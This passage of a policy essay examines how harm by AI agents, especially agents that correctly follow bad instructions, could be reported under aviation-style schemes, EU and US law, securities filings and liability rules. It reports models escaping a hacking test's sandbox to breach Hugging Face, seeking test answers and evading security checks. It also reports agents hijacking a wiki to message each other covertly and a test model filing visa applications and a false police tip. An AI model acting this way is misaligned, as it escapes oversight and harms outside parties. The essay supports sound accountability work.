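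Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same bargain. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray without anyone reporting it, but the public learns about most AI incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

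Flores's point about visibility is probably the most serious one for agents that cause harm by doing what they were told. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace may already be on a controller's screen, so the FAA's waiver of penalties is useful to the pilot. No regulator watches a company delete its own accounts, and the deletion may not break any rule, so a waiver would be of little use to the administrator.

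### Who is the pilot when an agent acts?

A pilot controls the aircraft, understands what happened, has a licence to lose and can file the report. When an AI agent acts, these things are true of different people or of nobody. The agent takes the actions but has no licence to lose, and what it writes after a bad result is weak evidence, as the apology in Lemos's case showed.

| Possible reporter | Knows best | Often can't see | Reason for silence |
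|---|---|---|---|
| User who gave the instruction | What they wanted and what they asked for | Settings, and harm to outsiders | Embarrassment, or satisfaction with the result |
| Engineer or administrator at the deployer | Permissions, logs and repairs | What another user meant | Fear of discipline |
| Deployer, as an organisation | Complaints, contracts and costs | Mistakes that staff fix without telling anyone | Lawsuits and reputation |
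| Software that reviews logs | Every recorded action and its time | Purpose, and harm outside the logs | None, but somebody must set it up and read the results |

Engineers and administrators are the closest match to pilots and mechanics. They can often tell why a correct action went wrong, and colleagues at other companies work with the same kinds of settings. They would report as individuals, so they wouldn't have to wait for a corporate decision. But the evidence usually belongs to their employer, so a scheme that relied on them would need the employer's permission to receive more than a general account.

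There are more ordinary users, and many will first think to complain to the company that made the agent. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what the harm was. Users who got what they wanted wouldn't fill in even a good form.

Outside researchers can find problems that neither users nor companies have noticed, such as the passwords saved in settings files. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for legal protection for these researchers, a standard report, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. It describes researchers who stay silent, or who tell only one developer about a flaw that several share. But the proposal concerns flaws in AI systems, and the 180-day rule was a flaw in a customer's policy that no outside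 researcher could have seen.

Automatic log review works best when an agent does something that security software already watches for. No firewall would have reacted to the 212 deletions, but according to Flores, a cloud firewall did flag an agent called ROME that the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The team assumed the alerts came from an ordinary security incident, and found the real cause only by comparing the times of the alerts with the agent's training records.

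Software could instead look for repairs. Suppose a company's agents delete 20,000 files and accounts in a year, and staff later restore or recreate 150 of them. Nobody can review all 20,000 deletions, but one person could go through the 150 repairs in a few days. The payment account would be among them, because the company would have to recreate it to pay its suppliers. The software could then send the administrator a report with the instruction and the times filled in, and a blank space for describing what happened. This method would still miss harm that nobody at the company had repaired.

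### What an aviation-style scheme for agents would need

Confidential reporting could work for AI agents as a way to spread lessons if it follows the reasoning behind ASRS's design and not just its form. The body that receives the reports should have no power to punish and nothing to sell. NIST fits this description better than an industry alliance, though an alliance could pass its members' reports to such a body, as airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems.

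The form should first ask what happened, and ask about the cause later or make that question optional. The scheme should accept reports of harm as well as near misses, including harm from actions that the agent had authority to take. Aviation's scheme can exclude accidents because a separate agency investigates them. AI agents have no equivalent agency, so if the scheme turned away serious cases, their lessons might be lost. It could accept these reports without offering any waiver, and state that any legal duty to report still applies.

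Protection has to come from whoever could punish the reporter, which for an administrator is usually the employer. A company could promise not to discipline staff who report within 10 days and meant no harm, even if they gave the instruction deliberately. It could still act on recklessness or concealment that it learned about from other sources. The promise would not stop a lawsuit, so organisations would need other reasons to take part.

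Removing identities also requires judgement. The FAA's version of the ASRS database left out aircraft make and model until 1995, which must have made it harder to spot problems specific to one type. A record about an agent should normally name the model and the tools it used, but not the company that deployed it. If only three companies use a tool, staff could describe it in general terms to the public and send the full details to its maker.

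The people harmed should be able to file too, on a much shorter form. A supplier could report only that a named customer's payment was a week late and that the customer blamed a deleted account. If the administrator had also sent a report, the database's staff could match the two before removing the names, as ASRS does with reports from pilots and controllers. The administrator might have written that the company restored the account within an hour, while the supplier could add that its own employees weren't paid that Friday.

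## Which laws would require such a case to be reported?

None of the AI laws that apply in December 2026 would clearly require anyone to report the 212 deleted accounts. These laws require reports from the developers of the most powerful models, and mainly for severe harm.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical care. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is usually the developer. The deadline depends on the harm:

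| Serious incident | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |
| Somebody's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause.

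None of this has much practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, an agent that tidies up office accounts would not normally be high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't cover it even if it caused serious damage.

### Is a correct action an "incident"?

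Some agents will be high-risk, though. Suppose an employer tells a recruitment agent to reject every applicant with a career gap of more than a year. The agent turns down 9,000 people, most of them women who had taken time off to raise children. The rule may well be unlawful discrimination, but the agent applied it correctly.

The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly results in one of the listed harms. The word "or" suggests that a system doesn't have to malfunction, but the Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident in two conflicting ways. The first description is a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed, which would exclude the recruitment agent. The second, from the OECD, requires only that the use of a system results in harm.

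The draft's examples include misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, which fit the narrower description better. But the Commission writes that the distinction between an incident and a malfunction isn't strict, and mentions malfunctions separately only to emphasise their importance. Both a provider that wanted to avoid reporting the 9,000 rejections and a regulator that wanted them reported could find support in the draft.

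The guidance on causation is clearer. It uses a but-for test, much as the AI Incident Database does, and covers indirect harm. For example, a system indirectly harms a patient if it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. However, the system must have been used for its intended purpose or in a foreseeable way, and unexpected user errors must not have caused the incident.

This limit could exclude many harmful successes, because the error is often in the user's instruction. The recruitment agent's provider could blame the employer's rule. A regulator could reply that employers have long been suspicious of career gaps, so the provider should have expected one to write such a rule.

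The harm must also be serious. Under the draft, interference with fundamental rights would have to be reported only if it is significant and on a large scale, which 9,000 rejections might satisfy. The seriousness of property damage would depend on whether the owner can still use the property, whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, a threshold that is easy to apply to a van but not to Lemos's database, which had no purchase price. The draft counts the permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible only when deciding whether critical infrastructure has been disrupted.

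The European Commission asked the public for examples when it announced the draft on its page *AI Act* (2025). A useful example to add would be a system that performs as intended and still causes serious harm.

### A cybersecurity law with a broader trigger

The draft guidance also quotes the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on network and information systems. This definition suits harmful successes better in one respect, since it requires neither a malfunction nor an attacker.

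Suppose an electricity company's agent followed the 180-day rule and deleted the account that dispatches its repair crews. The company would have to report the event if it caused, or could cause, severe disruption to its services. The organisation that runs the service is responsible for reporting, and it is likely to know both the rule the agent followed and the consequences.

NIS2 covers only essential and important organisations in certain sectors, so it would not cover a personal project like the one in the Prisma case. Its definition of an incident doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. An electricity company could accurately report that somebody had deleted an account without mentioning the agent, and a researcher looking for harm by agents would not find the case.

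### General-purpose models

The Act's other reporting duty already applies. It covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, such as those behind the leading agents. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

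The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

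Signatories must also monitor the media and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. OpenAI has signed the code, so Lemos's posts on X should have reached the responsible staff there. But one developer's lost data would probably not count as serious harm to property, and OpenAI could also point out that the project had mislabelled its own database.

OpenAI has filed at least one report. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report on 7 September but would not disclose when OpenAI filed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

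The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the case had no obvious reporting deadline. The code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The filing is mildly encouraging, since OpenAI reported an event that the rules may not have covered. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about, and it was outside researchers who found the agents' posts.

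### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the law covers four kinds of event:

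- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

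A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Harm on that scale counts only if the model behaved in certain ways, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists several of these behaviors. An agent that correctly applied a bad rule and destroyed $2 billion worth of business records would exceed the financial threshold without behaving in any of these ways.

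New York's RAISE Act originally had its own threshold, which included 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended version adopts California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and went looking for the test's answers. Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But it is hard to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

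KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception itself. The case that there was deception is also stronger now that an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, has found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

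The disagreement illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. The law makes deception a condition of reporting, but a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until somebody has investigated. They argue that this information should come from reports rather than be needed before one is filed. The same objection applies to any law that requires reports only of malfunctions, because somebody has to check the instruction and the log before ruling out that the agent did what it was told.

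OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but has asked the state to strengthen it since the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

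### Three cases under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to three events: an agent deletes a company's live database under a mistaken rule, OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test, and the agents of 3,000 patients overload a clinic's booking page.

| Law | Deleted company database | Test that reached real systems | Overloaded booking page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No. An office agent is the wrong type of system, and it is unclear whether a correct deletion is an "incident" | No. The models under test were not high-risk systems on the market | No. The patients' agents are the wrong type of system |
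| AI Act, general-purpose models (now) | Unlikely. The loss is probably too small, and the customer's rule caused it | Disputed. It was a cybersecurity breach, but the Act exempts research | Unlikely. The harm is too minor, and no model malfunctioned |
| SB 53, and the same definition in New York and Illinois | No. Nobody was hurt, and the agent deceived nobody | Arguably not. The deception clause may not apply | No. The harm is far below the threshold |

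The requirements on severity and type of system exclude more of these cases than the requirement of a malfunction does. Removing the word "malfunctioning" from the AI Act would therefore make little difference to whether the deleted database had to be reported. The clinic's case could count as serious if a patient who couldn't get an appointment ended up in hospital, since the Commission's draft counts hospitalisation as serious harm and includes indirect causes. But 3,000 agents running on several companies' models might have contributed, and each developer would see only its own share of the requests.

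### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act appears to have no provision for a laboratory test that accidentally becomes a real-world one.

OpenAI says that an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If the duty to report begins only when a model reaches the market, that model may have been exempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and customers were using it in July, so the AI Office could argue that the duty covered at least some of what happened.

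The Commission also made a broader argument, telling MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

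Uuk's view makes more sense of the exclusion for real-world testing, because a company whose server is hacked suffers the same harm whether or not the test was meant to reach that server. But that reasoning alone is not a firm enough basis for a fine, and treating every internal test as a market placement would leave little of the exemption. The think tank cep has asked the Commission to clarify how the rules apply to incidents before release. Its paper *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

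The Commission may soon have to take a position. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

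Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on those grounds might succeed without settling when a company must report. That question also matters when an agent causes harm by doing what it was told, since developers are often the first to use their own agents. If an unreleased agent deleted a supplier's records exactly as an engineer had asked, the exemption could determine whether the AI Office had a right to be told.

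### Who can read the reports

A report to an authority doesn't automatically reach the public or an incident database. SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The reports may not contain much, because the law requires little more than the date, a description of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model.

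The public will have to rely on a yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services writes for the governor and legislature. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the summary is anonymised and combines the incidents. It might show that the state received four reports about loss of control, but an engineer at another company would probably not learn from it what to change.

In the EU, national authorities must pass reports about high-risk systems to the Commission, and reports about fundamental rights also go to the public bodies that protect those rights. Arnold and Llerena add that the Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. An American regulator could therefore learn from the Commission about an incident that the AIID's editors never hear about.

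Authorities could keep the reports confidential and still publish the lessons without the company's name, as NASA does for pilots. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, wants wider laws to ensure the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it (Fortune, 2026).

### How far should a duty extend?

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the research centre CSET, proposes a much broader system that would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a shorter form for ordinary citizens, all sent to an independent body. It uses the OECD's definition, so harm from the use of a working system would qualify. Its template separates technical causes from others, such as weak governance, and the 180-day rule would clearly belong among the non-technical ones. An independent agency would investigate facts that the reporter couldn't know.

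Dixon and Frase would also make it mandatory to report near misses, but would leave the reporting of hazards voluntary. If a driverless car ran a stop sign at an empty junction, for example, its operator would have to report it. The Hugging Face case supports this. In late May, weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. A duty to report near misses might have brought in outsiders while there was still time to stop the test.

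Reporting near misses could be very burdensome, however. If 50,000 companies used agents and each had two near misses a month, they would file 1.2 million reports a year, about ten times as many as NASA receives from aviation. Most would probably be about files that somebody restored within minutes.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage participation or swamp an authority with poor reports. They note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They would start with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest to voluntary schemes.

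Their approach is more practical at first, but a narrow reporting requirement can have a lower threshold than California's. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and write that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A law that requires reports only of mass casualties, billion-dollar losses and deceptive models can't gather much evidence about agents that follow instructions. Arnold and Llerena argue that a short, simple report can reasonably have a lower threshold than a demanding one.

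A workable duty to report could cover any organisation whose agent permanently destroys other people's data, or causes them losses above a fixed sum, whether or not the agent malfunctioned. The company with the 212 accounts would have to report if its suppliers' losses exceeded that sum. A brief notice would be enough at first, covering what the agent was told to do, what it deleted, and who went unpaid. The authority could ask for the logs if several companies reported similar incidents. Reporting near misses could be mandatory only for frontier developers, which are few and run the riskiest tests.

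## What would make companies and users disclose these cases?

No law clearly requires the company with the 212 deleted accounts to report the deletions, so other companies will learn of its faulty rule only if somebody volunteers the information. Several people have a reason to do that after a malfunction, but most of those reasons are absent when an agent causes harm by doing what it was told.

### Who has a reason to speak?

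A user whose agent malfunctions can blame someone else's product, and complaining may bring a refund or a repair. But if the agent followed its instruction, the user has to publish that instruction along with the loss, and readers may decide that the user wrote it badly.

A developer can fix a malfunction and announce the fix. But when an agent has caused harm by doing what a customer asked, the developer can truthfully say that the product worked. Its engineers have nothing obvious to repair, and its sales staff won't want to accuse the customer of giving poor instructions.

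The deployer usually knows the most about what happened and also has the most to admit. To report the deletions, the company would have to say that its definition of an unused account was wrong, that it had let an agent delete accounts permanently, and that nobody had read the list first. A supplier's lawyer could use all three admissions against it. If the agent had misread the dates instead, the company could have presented itself as a victim and asked the developer for compensation.

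The suppliers have good reason to complain about the missing money, but they may never hear that an agent was involved. Once the company pays them, they have little reason to ask what caused the delay.

This argument about incentives lacks direct evidence, and some people do disclose their cases. Grigorev wrote publicly that the loss of his course platform was his own fault, and Bird described the gym case himself although his agent had harmed another member. Both work in technology and had readers who might respect their candour. A payments manager at a wholesaler would probably not earn that respect by disclosing a similar case.

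Goodwill may not be enough to make companies report, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a report would cost a company $2,000 in staff and legal time and carry a 5% chance of provoking a $100,000 claim, for an expected cost of $7,000. Suppose also that 300 other companies use the same rule, and that the report would spare each of them a 2% chance of losing $50,000. The report would save them a combined $300,000 on average, but the company that filed it would receive none of that money. A remedy can lower the cost of reporting, raise the cost of not reporting, or get the facts from somebody else.

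### What companies tell their investors

US securities filings offer some evidence of what companies disclose when disclosure is mandatory. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Harm to other people counts as material only if it could also cost the company money.

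Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much AI harm companies disclose in these filings. Of the 9,001 incidents described earlier, they kept the 1,901 that involved a registered company with filings both before and after the event. A language model assigned each incident, and each passage about AI in the companies' risk sections, to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. The researchers then checked whether each company had disclosed the incident's risk type beforehand, and whether it disclosed that risk type in its next regular filing or reported the incident in a filing about current events.

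| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents belong to a risk type that the company never disclosed, but the share varies widely with the kind of harm. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of "system failures", a group that includes false information, security weaknesses and unreliable performance. For "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power, they covered 2% (4 of 169 incidents). The gap was almost as wide among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, so large differences between companies don't explain it.

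These figures don't compare malfunctions with harmful successes, because the study's categories don't match that distinction. Under the codebook, an agent that deletes files has a capability or robustness problem, so the 212 accounts would count as system failures, the group that companies disclose most. Disinformation, on the other side of the comparison, is often misuse. One incident in the study does resemble a harmful success. In November 2024, Google changed how its search engine ranks pages, and independent news sites in Turkey lost 60–80% of their visitors as a result. If the new algorithms ranked pages as Google intended, nothing malfunctioned, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, never disclosed that type of risk.

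The study better supports the conclusion that companies disclose harm when it threatens to hurt them. In the category for AI safety and failures, filings disclosed a risk type for 383 incidents, and for 245 of those they named only the company itself as a possible victim. Companies might therefore report a case in which an agent followed instructions and harmed its deployer, but they probably wouldn't report one in which it harmed strangers.

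The results also fit the argument about deployers. Companies had previously disclosed the risk type in 58% of incidents when they provided the AI system, but in only 24% when they deployed somebody else's. Deployers may be reluctant to admit a bad instruction, but they may also rely on a general warning about defective products, or AI may be a small part of their business.

Companies disclosed 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in securities filings. The study counts an incident as undisclosed if the company described it on its blog but not to the SEC. It leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

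The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But an administrator can't learn much from a warning that AI "may produce errors", and only 23 incidents led a company to revise its existing warning in terms specific to the event.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares in October 2026 had an unusually long section on risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The risks include AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale" and a safety incident that could damage the company's reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors and wants companies to publish a second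 prospectus for the public.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite two precedents that suggest what such a document should contain. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But when the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to list those risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. An AI rule would probably be more informative if it required companies to describe actual events, as the mining rule did, because the cybersecurity guidance mostly produced warnings.

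### What followed disclosure in 2026

Companies deciding whether to report an incident voluntarily can look at what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day Anthropic published a report on this and similar incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder.

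According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by calling the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". It told all AI companies that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional", and that it would not tolerate delay. It didn't specify a penalty for companies that didn't report.

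On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to go public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

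Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigation therefore did not start as a punishment for that disclosure, though it may look that way. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also dates its start to the summer. In September 2025, the FTC had already asked seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, describes an investigation of OpenAI by several states in June 2026.

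The disclosures may still have widened the FTC's investigation or made it more urgent. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and the FTC demanded documents five days after Anthropic's report. No public information shows what the FTC would have asked for if Anthropic had disclosed nothing.

Other consequences are easier to trace to particular information. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, citing a news report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents. The companies had not disclosed some of these, so withholding information gave OpenAI only limited protection.

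OpenAI's disclosure was also less voluntary than it looks. Flores points out in his comment on CircleID that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it. He adds that Anthropic started looking through its own logs only after OpenAI's announcement. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents it didn't know about, a benefit OpenAI's lawyers would have had no reason to consider.

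A company whose agent caused harm by following instructions would see the drawbacks of disclosure in this history more clearly than the benefits. Nobody outside the company with the 212 accounts could detect the deletions, whereas Hugging Face could detect an intruder. The new federal demand might not cover such a case. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as covering "rogue behavior", which an obedient agent doesn't show, although the task force's own statement refers more broadly to "incidents involving their models".

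### Making a report easier to file

Some people stay silent because reporting is too much trouble. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that many researchers didn't know these systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. People who found a problem in several companies' models often had to fill out a separate form for each.

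FLARE-AI is a standard, open-source form built to fix this, after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporter first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send at once to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The system doesn't store a copy.

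Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, so the deleted accounts would qualify. But the first question presupposes a "flaw", which they define broadly as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An administrator could argue that the 180-day rule allowed a breach of an implicit policy of paying suppliers on time, but few would think of it that way. It would be better to ask first whether anybody suffered harm, and later whether the agent did what it was told. Since the code is open, the operators of an incident database could make that change themselves.

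The automatic routing also suits flaws in a model better than cases where an agent did what it was told. When a reporter names a model, the software suggests sending the report to its developer, because the developer can repair the model and protect every customer. But the people who most need to know about the 180-day rule are administrators at other companies, and they would hear of it only if the report also went to a public database.

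Testers used early versions of the form to report real flaws, and their complaints led to improvements, such as adding "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, leaving that to future research. An easier form would reduce the $2,000 in the invented example, but not the risk of a $100,000 claim.

A safe harbour addresses that kind of risk for outside researchers. It is a promise, by a company or in law, not to sue or ban people who look for problems in good faith and report them responsibly. Longpre and colleagues call this protection "essential", and it could encourage searches like the one that found working passwords in Claude Code's settings files. But it can help only with harm that outsiders can see, and they could not see the company's deletion rule.

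### Liability, insurance and logs

Victims have a stronger reason to come forward if they can get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

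A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including in reasonably foreseeable use. An agent that deletes exactly what its user specified could therefore be defective if a court decided that people are entitled to expect a warning before a permanent deletion. But a defect is easier to establish when a product malfunctions, because judges must presume one if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Someone harmed by an agent that did what it was told would need to rely on another presumption or prove the defect.

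The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A European whose agent deleted 15 years of family photos might have a claim. Lemos, whose agent emptied a production database, would not have one under these rules, and neither would suppliers that were paid late.

Liability can both force disclosure and discourage it. A court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Such an order could reveal an agent's instructions and permissions that nobody would have volunteered. But the prospect of an order also gives a company a reason to say as little as possible beforehand, and to settle before the evidence becomes public.

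Insurance works differently, because the company has to describe its loss to get paid. If the company with the 212 accounts had a policy covering losses caused by agents, it would tell the insurer about the deletions within days. Companies would report harmful successes as well as malfunctions only if their policies covered losses from an agent's actions, not just from software errors.

Medicine offers a precedent for learning from insurance claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists has studied insurers' closed malpractice claims since the 1980s and found that many severe injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. A claim did not require an equipment failure. To allow similar studies, insurers of AI agents would have to pool their claims and remove clients' names, but they may prefer to keep the data to themselves for setting prices. Their records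 would also miss losses too small to claim for, and harm to outsiders who never sought compensation from the insured company.

A duty to keep logs preserves the facts until somebody has a reason to look, though it doesn't make anybody disclose them. Anthropic found the May visa application in late September, which it could hardly have done without records from the time. Without a duty, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to delete its logs early, since they could help a claimant. A legal minimum retention period would bar all companies from doing so.

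### Assessors inside the laboratories

The newest approach gives outsiders part of the decision about what to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

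METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

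OpenAI followed with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), gives each organisation an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

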